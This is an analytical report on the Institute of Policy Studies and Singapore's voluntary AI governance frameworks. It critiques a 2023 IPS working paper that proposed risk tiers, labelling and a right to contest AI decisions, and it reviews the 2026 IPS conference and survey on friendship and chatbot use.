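# The Institute of Policy Studies and Singapore's debate on AI governance

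## What IPS is and who makes Singapore's AI rules

The Institute of Policy Studies (IPS) is a public policy think tank at the National University of Singapore. Its researchers survey public opinion, publish papers, and hold conferences and private discussions on social, economic and cultural questions, including the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). IPS cannot make or enforce rules. The government does that, and responsibility for AI lies mainly with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 2024. The ministry oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops AI guidance and testing tools, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator. These two agencies are legally one body because the data protection act designates IMDA as the commission.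 This may be why some accounts credit IMDA with documents that others credit to PDPC.

Nearly all the guidance these agencies have written specifically for AI is voluntary, and IPS researchers have criticised it partly for that reason.

### The institute

IPS opened in 1988 and was the idea of Goh Chok Tong, then first deputy prime minister. In an anniversary speech reported in *A Night of Celebration and Joyful Reflection* (Sim, 2013), the institute's director, Janadas Devan, recalled Goh's reasoning that governance was becoming more complex and that public policy was too important to leave to public servants alone. Goh is still the institute's founding patron.

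An independent board ran IPS for its first twenty years. In 2008 IPS joined the university's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (LKYSPP) as an autonomous research centre. On 1 April 2026 it left the school and became a research institute of the university in its own right, again with an independent board of governors (Institute of Policy Studies, 2026). Its staff, programmes and publications carried over. Many descriptions of IPS are out of date and still place it in the school.

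IPS's working methods have changed little. It holds conferences and seminars, runs closed-door discussions (by invitation, usually with no public record of who said what), publishes papers and surveys public opinion on policies. It also tests some policy ideas in small pilot programmes. IPS can use this work to collect opinion and present it to officials, who are free to ignore it.

### From a discussion paper to the Model Framework

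Singapore's guidance on AI began in June 2018, when PDPC published a discussion paper on AI and personal data. IPS researchers Soon and Tan (2023) describe it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* as a preliminary analysis for companies that develop or adopt AI commercially. PDPC imposed no requirements in the paper, but proposed that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that the design should put the individual customer's interests first.

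That year MCI also announced the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which gathers views from businesses, trade associations and consumers. The council advises the government on problems that arise when private companies use AI, but does not regulate. MCI also announced funding for a five-year research programme, which went to Singapore Management University for a new Centre for AI and Data Governance. The government therefore had its own source of outside advice on AI, and a university centre was studying the subject, five years before Soon and Tan published their paper.

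The discussion paper became the Model AI Governance Framework. PDPC released the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019. WongPartnership's *Introduction of a Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, lists the purposes of the release as public consultation, pilot adoption and feedback. A year later, with advice from the council, PDPC released the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). Later editions still build on it.

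PDPC wrote it for organisations of any size and sector that deploy AI at scale. A firm whose ordinary office software now happens to contain some AI falls outside it. There are two guiding principles: decision-making with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's well-being and safety come first. PDPC grants that nobody can achieve the first of these perfectly and recommends getting as close as possible. The practical advice covers four areas:

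- internal governance, meaning who in the organisation answers for the AI and how it manages the risks;
- how far a human should take part in each decision;
- operations, including the quality of the data and the upkeep of the model;
- communication with the people whom the AI affects.

How much of this an organisation should do depends on the likelihood and severity of harm to individuals. PDPC contrasts medical diagnosis, where a wrong automatic decision matters a great deal, with product recommendations. It also published a self-assessment guide that organisations can use to compare their practices with the framework.

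The document is voluntary, and anyone who adopts it must still follow existing law and the rules of particular sectors, such as finance or healthcare. PDPC left out some large matters, including legal liability for AI and AI's effects on employment and competition. The document mentions algorithm audits, which examine how a model actually operates, only as something a regulator may request in an investigation.

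Two more frameworks extend this one to newer technology. The first, from May 2024, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and is a reference for everyone who builds or deploys it. Its nine headings are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), safety research, and AI for the public good.

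Singapore's guidance then extended to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a task over several steps, for example by changing a database or making a payment. The minister, Josephine Teo, announced IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. IMDA advises them to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, to test and monitor the agent, and to tell users what it can do and what they remain responsible for.

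This framework is also voluntary. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would turn it into an enforceable standard for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the framework as necessary, but it named no condition that would make the framework enforceable.

### AI Verify and the national strategies

Alongside these texts, Singapore has AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies developing or using AI can use to check their own systems against 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. IMDA launched it in May 2022 as a pilot for a small group of companies. In June 2023, Singapore announced the AI Verify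 Foundation, through which outside developers help build the tools.

AI Verify runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For other principles, a company goes through process checks, which review how it built and manages the system. In the pilot, IMDA left out testing for data governance, security and inclusive growth, partly because established methods and open-source tools were not always available. Using AI Verify is voluntary, and a good result does not certify ethical conduct. Soon and Tan cite an article in which PDPC and IMDA officials said that the software helps validate companies' claims about their systems but does not set the standard those systems should meet.

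Since October 2026, a company that would rather not do its own testing can use an accredited tester. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that the foundation had accredited its first five firms, for a year at a time and only for specific kinds of test. One of them, PwC Singapore, also contributed a case study to the agentic framework. It is fairly typical in Singapore for companies that will use this guidance, or sell services around it, to help draft it.

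The National AI Strategy is separate from the frameworks. It is a plan for the state and its partners and sets no rules for companies. The government launched the first version in 2019, with five national projects and the goal of leading in the development and use of AI in nine sectors by 2030, including healthcare, education, finance and transport. The second version came out in December 2023. Comparing the two in *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) find that the second puts less emphasis on national projects and more on the public good, international competition and the supply of talent, computing power and data. The second strategy has 15 actions and 10 "enablers", and governance falls under the enabler called a "trusted environment". In July 2026, the member of parliament Alex Yeo quoted a firmer statement from a later update, that the government will "regulate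 or legislate where necessary and effective".

### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a company in Singapore receives several thousand job applications a year and buys software to rank them. If it follows the Model Framework, it first decides who is responsible for the software, writes procedures for managing the risks and trains its recruiters. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) lists these steps for managers. The company then chooses how much to let the software decide alone. PDPC advises weighing how severe, likely and reversible any harm would be, and whether human review is feasible at that volume. A good applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses the chance of a job and may never find out why, which is a reason for a recruiter to check rejections as well as the shortlist. But the framework sets no minimum level of human review, so a company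 could weigh the same factors, conclude that the software may reject people unaided, and still say it had followed the guidance.

The company would then look for bias in the data and the model. For instance, software trained on past hiring decisions may favour men if past managers did. The company would also retune the model from time to time and decide what to tell applicants about the software's role.

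IMDA's agentic framework includes a real case of this kind. X0PA, a software company, sells AI agents for recruitment, but its customers' recruiters still make the shortlisting and final selection decisions. They see a matching score with reasons for the ranking, can override it, and receive training on cases the agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. The case study shows how a vendor can apply the guidance seriously, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards work, because it contains no figures on how often recruiters overrule the agents or how often the agents are wrong. In the same document, IMDA recommends that organisations track how often people overrule agents, because a very low rate may mean that they are approving whatever the machine proposes.

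With AI Verify, the company could also test whether the ranking software treats different groups unequally, whether the rankings can be explained, and how reliable they remain when the input changes. It would get a report that it could show to customers or applicants.

No agency can fine the company for ignoring the frameworks, because they are voluntary, but general law still applies. The Personal Data Protection Act governs how the company collects, uses and discloses applicants' data. MDDI (2026) told parliament in July that employers who use AI must still meet the requirements for fair and merit-based employment in the "upcoming" Workplace Fairness Act. Nine months earlier, MDDI (2025) had already counted that act among the laws covering many AI risks, although it was not yet in force. Until it takes effect, an employer whose software discriminates is subject mainly to existing guidelines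 on fair employment. The rejected applicant also has to suspect that something went wrong, which is difficult without knowing that software ranked the applications.

### The case for voluntary guidance, and the objection

The government's fullest defence of this arrangement is *Governing AI* (2025), an article in Ethos, a journal for public officers. It argues that officials cannot foresee every risk in such a fast-moving field, and that a general AI law passed too early might be ineffective or impossible to enforce. It also argues that existing law already covers many of the harms, whatever tool is used to cause them. For example, the authorities can order corrections to false news online whether a person or a machine wrote it. Where there is a gap, amending an existing law may be better than replacing it.

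Teo (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that Singapore holds aviation, healthcare and finance to high standards, but that the science of AI safety is still at an early stage. MDDI said in its July reply that sector guidelines, which are voluntary, also give feedback to agencies considering future policy.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. Allen and colleagues call the approach "quasi-regulation", in which a government influences what businesses do without formal rules, and they point out that Singapore's government can pass laws quickly when it wants to. A company that expects a law has some reason to behave well before it passes.

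The Ethos article itself concedes the weak point in the official case, which is that dealing with the harm AI causes is different from preventing it. Anti-discrimination law helps an applicant after an employer has treated that person unfairly. Prevention depends on the steps in the frameworks, which are optional.

Manoj Harjani made a broader version of the objection in 2025 in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. At Davos that January, the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, had described "a very light touch in terms of regulation". Harjani doubts that existing law plus voluntary guidance is enough for the riskier uses of AI. He sees three challenges ahead for Singapore and calls steering between China and the United States perhaps the most daunting. Another is the safety and reliability of AI systems. He argues that most discussion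 of AI governance is about accidental harm such as bias, and that too little attention goes to people who deliberately try to fool systems such as self-driving cars or doors that open by face recognition. Such attacks are hard to detect and could have serious consequences.

Harjani argues from what could happen and does not describe a case in which Singapore's laws failed, so the article does not settle the question. The 2020 framework supports his argument in one respect, because PDPC expressly left out catastrophic failure caused by cyber-attacks on organisations that depend heavily on AI. IMDA has since filled part of that gap with its agentic framework, which covers at some length attackers who feed an agent hidden instructions or corrupt its memory. But the framework is still only advice, which companies can ignore.

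Much therefore depends on who follows the guidance. Soon and Tan, citing MCI, name DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft among the adopters of the Model Framework. These are large companies with compliance departments and reputations to protect, and they would probably have done much of this anyway. Their adoption is weak evidence of how a small firm with a cheap screening tool would behave. The government may no longer think guidance is enough for every use. By October 2026, it was considering stronger measures for the riskiest uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

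## What IPS has proposed in writing

The fullest statement by IPS researchers on AI rules is Working Paper No. 52, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from August 2023. Carol Soon, then head of the institute's Society and Culture department, wrote it with Beverly Tan, a research assistant. They call the voluntary frameworks a necessary first step but argue that Singapore should now consider legal requirements for some kinds of AI.

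IPS uses its working papers to circulate unfinished research early. The proposals in this one come from two IPS researchers and do not commit the institute, because a notice in the paper states that the views are the authors' alone.

### The comparison behind the proposals

Soon and Tan read Singapore's published guidance and did not interview companies or test software. They listed 14 principles and ticked the ones they found in each of four documents: AI Verify, PDPC's 2018 discussion paper, the Model Framework, and FEAT, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms. They left out the government's AI handbook for public officers because it states no ethical principles.

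Half of the rows are enough to show the pattern:

| Principle | AI Verify | 2018 discussion paper | Model Framework | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Transparency | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Explainability | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Accountability | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Robustness | ✓ | | | |
| Contestability | | | | |
| AI literacy | | | | |

AI Verify has the most ticks, with 11. Two rows have no ticks. One is contestability, the ability of a person affected by an AI decision to challenge it and seek a remedy. The other is literacy, meaning public education about AI.

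A second table compares AI Verify with seven foreign documents. Five of them have a tick for contestability: the European Union's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI, and frameworks from Britain, Australia and the United States. Only two, a set of Chinese ethical norms and Japan's principles for AI, have a tick for literacy. Singapore was therefore unusual in omitting contestability, but not in omitting literacy.

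The method is crude, because a document gets a tick for mentioning a principle, however weakly. China's legally binding rules on generative AI and Britain's voluntary framework get the same tick for contestability. AI Verify gets a tick for security, although IMDA had left security out of the pilot tests.

The blanks are even less reliable. Soon and Tan concede later in the paper that the Model Framework mentions letting consumers contest AI decisions, though without detail on how. They also reproduce an annex in which PDPC lists principles that a company may want to adopt. One entry recommends impartial avenues of redress that outsiders can see, and a named person or office responsible for timely remedies. The annex also lists accountability, robustness and security, yet the Model Framework has no tick for any of them.

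PDPC offers the annex as a collection of other bodies' principles, for companies to use where "relevant and desired", so Soon and Tan may not have counted it as part of the framework itself. But they do not explain their criteria for a tick. They also leave robustness and reproducibility blank in the second edition's column, although they write that this edition introduced both.

It would have been more accurate to conclude that Singapore's guidance mentioned redress but did not specify what companies should do. That gap is smaller than the empty row suggests, though it still gives some support to the resulting proposal. The comparison also covers only the content of documents, and Soon and Tan have no evidence of how companies handle complaints in practice. A bank could run a good appeals desk without any framework recommending it, or a company could adopt every framework and still ignore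 complaints.

### Legal duties and risk tiers

Soon and Tan object to the voluntary approach mainly because a company loses nothing by ignoring the guidance. They suggest that the government might legally require developers to exercise due diligence when building AI systems, and companies that deploy those systems to assess the risks properly.

As an example of due diligence, Soon and Tan suggest that developers could have a legal duty to protect the security and privacy of the data they collect and use for training. This is the least developed of the proposals. Singapore already had a data protection act, and Soon and Tan note that PDPC was about to issue guidelines on how the act applies to AI, but they do not explain what a new duty would add.

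The proposal for risk tiers goes further. The Model Framework advises companies to do more where the risk is greater, but it does not define high or low risk, so each company judges its own risk. Soon and Tan recommend borrowing from the EU's AI Act, which they describe as having three tiers. The EU bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, imposes legal requirements on high-risk uses, and leaves most of the rest to voluntary codes. Soon and Tan want developers and users of high-risk systems in Singapore to meet a set of baseline requirements, which the law could make compulsory.

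The EU counts software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. If Singapore did the same and copied the EU's requirements, the company that screens job applicants could no longer decide for itself that the risk was low. The company and its supplier would need a risk management system, technical documentation, records of what the software did, and human oversight.

Soon and Tan point to the EU's examples of high-risk uses, which include biometric identification, law enforcement, employment and the administration of legal processes, but do not draw up a list for Singapore. They also do not say which agency would enforce the requirements or what the penalties should be. A ministry could take the paper as a reason to start work on tiers, but would have to design them itself.

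The paper also contains a factual error about the EU. Soon and Tan write that the EU was the first to legislate and passed the AI Act in June 2023, but at that point the European Parliament had only adopted its position for negotiations with the member states. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement that December, as a later article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy reports. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Yeong's (2024) Straits Times article, *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*.

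The mistake matters because Soon and Tan use the Act as evidence that governments were moving from guidance to legislation. Their other main example, China's rules on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023 but apply only to services open to the Chinese public and have no comparable tiers. When the paper came out, none of the jurisdictions in its comparison had a general AI law of the kind it recommended. The EU has one now, so the error no longer weakens the proposal much, but it did make Singapore look further behind in 2023 than it was.

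### Labels on chatbots and generated content

Soon and Tan are firmer on labelling than elsewhere. They write that developers or deployers "should be required" to label AI systems that act like a person, such as chatbots, or the content those systems produce. Their reason is that people can no longer tell AI from humans. They cite a survey by Tooltester, a website that reviews software, in which almost 2,000 Americans recognised ChatGPT's writing less than half the time. Both the EU's Act and China's rules include labelling requirements.

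The survey supports the claim that people are easily fooled, at least by AI-generated text from early 2023. It isn't evidence that labels would help, since people who want to deceive have reason to leave them off. Soon and Tan also worry about deepfakes and large-scale disinformation, but a labelling duty would probably do least to stop the people who make them.

### A right to challenge decisions

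The paper's most distinctive proposal is on contestability, because it starts from the person affected by AI. Singapore's frameworks address the companies that build and use AI. Soon and Tan argue that the frameworks should also protect individuals, particularly where a decision can affect someone's life or quality of life.

Soon and Tan draw on three foreign frameworks, all voluntary at the time. Britain made "contestability and redress" one of its five principles, whereas international guidelines had treated it as part of transparency. Australia called for a timely process for challenging the use or results of an AI system. The United States, in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, added access to a person who can consider and fix the problem. Soon and Tan go further by suggesting that Singapore consider a law that would allow anyone wrongly affected by an AI-powered decision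 to challenge the result and seek redress, and would require companies to provide a channel for such complaints.

This would give the rejected job applicant something that the voluntary frameworks do not. Soon and Tan do not say whether the applicant could appeal to anyone outside the company, whether the company would have to give its reasons, or who would have to prove that the decision was wrong. The value of the right depends on these details. It would be worth little if the applicant could only ask the same recruiter to reconsider.

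As under existing law, the applicant would first have to know that software was involved. The labelling proposal would not ensure this, because it is meant to inform people who interact with an AI system or see its output. An applicant who uploads a CV and later gets a rejection email may do neither. The American blueprint has a separate principle of notice and explanation, which Soon and Tan list in their review but do not include in their recommendations.

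### Small firms and the cost of regulation

Soon and Tan also criticise the government's choice of companies to consult. The firms that took part in the AI Verify pilot or supplied case studies were mostly large finance and technology companies such as HSBC, DBS, Microsoft and Google. Soon and Tan found only two medium-sized companies, both based overseas, among the Model Framework's case studies. Yet Singapore's start-up directory listed nearly 600 AI-related start-ups at the time, and many more small businesses may have been using AI.

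They recommend consulting small and medium-sized firms in more sectors, starting with those that the first National AI Strategy singled out, such as education and transport. They reason that small firms have less money and expertise, and may be unwilling or "simply unable" to comply with strict rules.

That caution is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A shop with twenty employees that buys a cheap screening tool uses AI for the same purpose as a bank, and the applicant it wrongly rejects loses just as much. Under the proposed tiers, both employers would be users of a high-risk system. Soon and Tan do not suggest an exemption, a longer deadline or financial help for the smaller one, and they do not estimate what compliance would cost either. Consultation might later answer these questions.

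Soon and Tan also end by warning policymakers against "stunting economic growth", and they phrase most of their legal proposals as things the government "could" or "might" consider. This may be tact from researchers who want officials to read their work, but it also makes the paper less of a break with the official position than its individual proposals suggest. A larger omission is evidence that the proposals are needed. Soon and Tan cite foreign reports of biased hiring tools and AI-made campaign material, but no case in which an AI system harmed someone in Singapore and existing law gave no remedy.

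### AI literacy, in 2023 and 2026

The paper's last recommendation is better public education about AI. Soon and Tan looked at two free courses from AI Singapore, a national AI programme, and found that the courses explained what AI is and why good data matters, but included little on how to use AI responsibly. They proposed teaching the benefits and risks of AI more widely, including in primary and secondary schools, as the Chinese province of Zhejiang was doing, and in non-profit organisations.

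IPS has followed up this proposal at much greater length than the others. In February 2026 it published *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore* (Working Paper No. 71), by Chew Han Ei, the head of its Governance and Economy department, with Soon and a research assistant, Harkiran Kaur. Chew, Soon and Kaur (2026) start from a survey in which 73 per cent of people in Singapore said they used AI regularly, the highest share among advanced economies, and point out that frequent use is not the same as competence. They also describe an "AI divide" with three levels: access to AI, the ability to use it, and what people gain or lose from it. Some of the losses fall on people who do not use AI at all, such as an elderly person deceived by a scammer's deepfake.

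By then Singapore had many more courses than in 2023, including school modules on using AI safely and workshops on generative AI for the elderly. Chew and colleagues complain that different agencies run them with no common baseline. They compared four public programmes with the European Commission's framework for digital skills, again using a checklist table. All four cover safety and how to find and judge information. Only the education ministry's plan also covers communication, creating content and solving problems.

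The method has the same weakness as before, though Chew and colleagues partly disclose it this time. They say in a footnote that the material they reviewed from one programme, by the Cyber Security Agency, was an infographic on deepfakes. It gets the same tick for safety as the education ministry's whole plan. They also left out AI Singapore, whose courses the 2023 paper had criticised, because they could not find enough public information about the skills it sets out to teach.

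The paper proposes a single framework that agencies, schools and employers could all use to design courses. It combines basic digital skills, AI-specific skills, career-related skills and general abilities such as judgement and adaptability. The paper states that the framework does not replace regulation, and that institutions and platforms share responsibility for making AI safe. Still, the framework places far fewer demands on companies than the 2023 proposals did. Teaching people that screening software can be biased does not give them the power to make an employer reconsider a decision.

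### Later articles, and Soon's departure

Soon and Tan promised in 2023 to keep their paper up to date, but IPS's page for it shows no revised edition. IPS instead published papers on narrower subjects, first *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (Working Paper No. 56, Soon and Quek, 2024) and then the literacy framework. Neither updates the general proposals, so the case for risk tiers and a right of redress still rests on a survey of the rules as they stood in mid-2023, before Singapore issued its frameworks for generative AI and AI agents.

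Soon and Tan also wrote a short article for a wider public based on the paper, *AI comes with risks, and more can be done to minimise them*, which appeared on 25 August 2023. It opened with AI Trailblazers, a government scheme announced a month earlier that aimed to produce 100 uses of generative AI in 100 days. In September 2024, Soon and Samantha QuekCondensed their elections paper into a similar article, *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*.

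Soon sounded more cautious in early 2024, when the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy quoted her in an article on AI regulation. She distinguished hard regulation, meaning rules and laws, from soft regulation such as industry codes and certification. She said too little regulation harms people and organisations, while too much stifles innovation. She thought a significant number of countries could agree on common principles even if the whole world could not. Her quoted remarks do not repeat the call for binding requirements, though that could reflect the journalist's choice of quotes as much as any change of mind.

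Soon has since left IPS. Her articles still carried an IPS affiliation in September 2024, but the literacy paper of February 2026 lists her as deputy head of the university's Department of Communications and New Media. A profile by the university's Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR) lists the same post and adds that she is vice-chair of Singapore's Media Literacy Council. Her more recent articles, such as *Will Meta's US settlement change how Singapore regulates social media?* (2026), are therefore not IPS work. In one of them, *Fighting online harms for a safer digital space in Singapore*, Soon returns to a theme of the 2023 paper, calling for minimum standards for online platforms and effective redress for their users.

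### What IPS staff wrote in 2026

IPS staff have continued to write about AI, but mostly about its social effects. Laurel Teo, who now heads Soon's former department, wrote about class and gender gaps in *To win the AI adoption race* in February 2026. Chew wrote about inequality across Southeast Asia in *AI's Real Inequality Risk*, published by an outside body, the Tech for Good Institute. He argued that people with low AI literacy may be more vulnerable to deepfakes and long-running financial scams.

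Liang Kaixin, a senior associate director at IPS who works in public relations, wrote *Anxious about AI, I went back to school* (2026) for the broadcaster CNA. She describes taking a part-time master's degree in AI and points to a gap in government support. Workers aged 40 and above can receive S$300 a month while they take certain part-time courses, but not for a master's degree, which she thinks is far more likely to lead to a new career. Her proposal draws on her own and her classmates' experience and concerns training subsidies, not rules for AI.

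The article closest to governance is *AI use needs a cautionary pause when it comes to public opinion polling*, which CNA published on 28 May 2026. Pereira and Xing, of the institute's Social Lab, discuss the use of language models to simulate how people would answer a survey. They acknowledge that this can work, citing researchers at Stanford University who built profiles of more than 1,000 people from long interviews and predicted their survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy. But they also describe how, in March, the American news outlet Axios reported findings on public trust in doctors and nurses that turned out to come entirely from simulated respondents.

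They advise treating simulated answers as a starting point and continuing to ask real people, who may support a policy and still worry about how officials will carry it out. They call for guardrails without saying whether these should be law. IPS conducts surveys itself, so it has some interest in the matter, but the concern is reasonable because a ministry that consulted a model instead of the public could miss objections that the model had no data on.

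Liang's article and the one on polling also appeared on IPS Commons, a policy commentary website the institute has run since 2012. The site also invites outside contributions, so an article there may have no IPS author. Its front page has recently carried pieces on ageing, marriage, national service and ministerial pay, but none on AI governance.

IPS is also seeking proposals from people who are not researchers. On 18 July 2026, according to IPS, about 50 developers, artists, business leaders, teachers and students met for the first workshop of Citizens ReAssembled, a citizens' panel on AI and the creative industries. The organisers chose people who were cautious, supportive or ambivalent about AI, to test whether they could find common ground. The Singapore University of Technology and Design is evaluating the project with money from a fund it set up with IPS. The panel is due to draft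 policy proposals over four workshops.

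## What happens at IPS conferences and closed-door dialogues

Singapore Perspectives, the conference IPS holds every January, is much larger than the citizens' panel. In 2026, 1,200 people attended the in-person day, according to the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update Issue February 2026* (2026). Five members of the government spoke at the conference, two of them from MDDI, the ministry in charge of AI policy. But judging by the programme, published speeches and press coverage, the conference treated AI mainly as something that changes how people make friends and trust each other, and hardly at all as something to regulate. IPS has come closer to discussing rules for AI at other events, most of which it organised with a ministry.

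### Singapore Perspectives 2026

The conference's theme was "Fraternity". The Institute of Policy Studies (2026) lists rapid digitalisation among the changes affecting how Singaporeans connect, alongside demographic change, social stratification and an unsettled world. IPS held two panels online on 20 January and three at a convention centre on 26 January, followed by a dialogue with Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong.

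The first online panel, "Tech and Ties", was the only one specifically about emerging technologies. The conference programme describes it as a presentation of an IPS survey and a discussion of what the findings mean for policy (Institute of Policy Studies, 2026). Mathew Mathews, who heads the institute's Social Lab, presented the survey. The other speakers were Kokil Jaidka, a communications researcher at the university, and Grace Ann Chua, a co-founder of Friendzone, a social enterprise that brings young people together for conversation.

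This was also the only one of the five panels without a member of the government. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI who used to run IMDA, would have been an obvious person to ask about chatbots and the law, but he spoke on the next panel, about how to involve citizens in difficult policy questions.

According to The Star's *One in 10 Singaporeans do not have close friendships* (2026), Jaidka argued that chatbots offer interaction without obligation. Users never have to give anything back, so they do not build the shared experiences and mutual dependence that help people develop socially. Chua said digital platforms make it easy to turn strangers into acquaintances, but people often struggle to become closer. They judge each other's sincerity by small signals such as the speed of a reply.

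The remedies in the press reports are social. Jaidka wanted institutions that make friendships easier to keep up, and Friendzone is looking into repeated, low-pressure meetings for young people. Jaidka's argument could also support rules on how companies design chatbots, but the reports mention no such proposal. The labels Soon and Tan proposed in 2023 would not help much here, because people who confide in a chatbot generally know it is a machine.

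### The survey of friendship and chatbots

IPS surveyed 3,713 citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and above in October and November 2025. It defined close friends as people respondents felt at ease with and could confide in or call on for help, excluding relatives and romantic partners. Respondents also described their friends' gender, ethnicity, age, nationality, education and type of housing, so IPS could compare people with more and less varied friendships.

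In the survey, 89.5 per cent of respondents had at least one close friend, and more than nine in ten said they had first met all their close friends in person. Only 23.2 per cent had an online friend, meaning someone they first met online and mainly kept in touch with there. Among people with more varied friendships, 42.6 per cent reported a strong sense of inclusion, compared with 30.9 per cent of those with less varied friendships.

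The survey also asked about AI chatbots, which 64 per cent of respondents used, according to Ngo (2026), in *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*. The figures for particular uses need some care. Press reports say that 81.2 per cent used chatbots to search for information, which is more than the share who used them at all. These must therefore be percentages of users. Multiplying them by 0.64 gives a rough share of everyone in the survey:

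| Use of chatbots | Share of users | Rough share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 81.2% | 52% |
| Help with work or study | 61% | 39% |
| Advice on personal matters | 21.6% | 14% |
| Job or career advice | 18.7% | 12% |
| Casual conversation | 11.8% | 8% |
| Emotional support or mental health help | 10.2% | 7% |

About one respondent in seven had asked a chatbot for personal advice, not one in five as in Ngo's headline. Bernama's headline, *Most Singaporeans Turn To AI Chatbots For Tasks, Not Friendship* (2026), matches the survey figures more closely. Emotional support was still a fairly common use in some groups. Women were about twice as likely as men to seek it from a chatbot, and people aged 21 to 35 were more than twice as likely as those aged 51 and over.

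Many people used chatbots but were wary of them. Overall, 92.8 per cent said people should be more careful with them, and 75.3 per cent thought they could give harmful advice. But 74.7 per cent of the youngest group trusted them at least somewhat, compared with 53.1 per cent of the oldest.

The findings reported in the press concern habits and worries. They include nothing on whether the government should regulate chatbots or who should be liable when one gives harmful advice. An official could equally cite the 92.8 per cent figure as a reason for new rules or for more public education.

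### How Lau and Gan used the institute's research

Jasmin Lau, a minister of state at MDDI and the education ministry, spoke on 26 January on a panel called "Rethinking Social Capital in a Smart Nation". Chew Han Ei, the lead author of the institute's AI literacy framework, moderated it. Lau called social capital a "common bank of trust" and said technology was depleting it, according to Mothership's *I feel incredibly lonely despite meeting so many people* (2026). She argued that companies design technology to remove friction. It shows people views they already hold and lets them delete the rest, so they get little practice at the uncomfortable conversations that deepen a relationship. She gave the example of a resident who had complained about a neighbour's bicycle without speaking to the neighbour. Lau talked to the neighbour and quickly settled the matter.

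Lau also cited an earlier IPS study, in which the average number of close friends fell from about 11 in 2018 to about 6 in 2024. She linked such findings to social media and AI, according to *Singapore This Week* (2026) in Jom, an independent magazine that calls IPS "government-adjacent".

The evidence for blaming AI chatbots is weak. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, and the pandemic fell in the middle of it. In the 2025 survey, people without close friends tended to be older and poorer, while chatbot users tended to be younger and better educated. This isn't the pattern one would expect if chatbots were a main cause of friendlessness, though it doesn't rule them out as a cause, because young people meet potential friends at school and work whatever software they use.

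Jom objected that Lau had left out how much people now need their phones to reach public services. In the question session, Lau said that the government's own use of technology would give officials more time for work that requires empathy. In NUS's account, *Mindset shifts for a kinder, happier Singapore* (2026), the closest she came to discussing regulation was saying that she considers how to keep online spaces safe at work and manages her children's screen time as a parent. The panellists stressed that no policy can succeed unless individuals choose to engage with one another. As with the literacy framework, most of the effort would fall on the public and little on the companies that make the technology.

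Gan closed the conference. IPS director Janadas Devan, who also held posts in the Prime Minister's Office and MDDI, moderated the dialogue. In *DPM Gan Kim Yong's Opening Remarks*, Gan (2026) drew three observations from the new survey: close relationships still form mostly in person, people with more varied friends report more trust and belonging, and social networks follow existing social and economic divisions. He then argued that fraternity makes Singapore more competitive, more resilient in a crisis and surer of its national identity.

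Gan's argument about competitiveness went beyond the survey data. He reasoned that people with varied friendships report more trust, and that a trusting society is easier for foreign professionals to settle in, which helps Singapore attract them. The survey supports only the first step, and only as a correlation, since trusting people may find it easier to make varied friends. It also covered only citizens and permanent residents, not foreigners still deciding whether to come. This does not make Gan's conclusion wrong, but a minister who cites a survey at the conference where IPS released it can make a political argument sound better supported than it is.

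Gan mentioned AI once, as something "beginning to influence productivity, decision-making, and everyday routines". He did not use the survey's chatbot findings or mention any AI governance framework, although Josephine Teo had announced the framework for AI agents in Davos four days earlier. Gan himself had talked about light-touch regulation there a year before. He probably left these subjects out because the theme called for a speech about social ties.

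### Earlier conferences

Earlier themes were also broad, including "Work" in 2023 and "Community" in 2025. The 2025 conference led fairly directly to the 2026 one. The Straits Times' *Signs of social cohesion coming under strain in Singapore* (2025) reports that Devan opened the 2025 conference by describing a fall in close friendships, which Lau cited a year later. Devan added that high social capital "literally saves lives", citing Singapore's handling of the pandemic.

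Another 2025 panel discussed business and society. According to Harleen Kaur's *Community and the Market* (2025), speakers traced the growth of large private companies and described the trouble small social enterprises have finding money and volunteers.

IPS was therefore already studying social capital, and in 2026 it added AI as another possible influence. This probably explains the lack of discussion about regulation better than reluctance does, especially as IPS has raised the subject at other events.

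### Events at which AI rules came up

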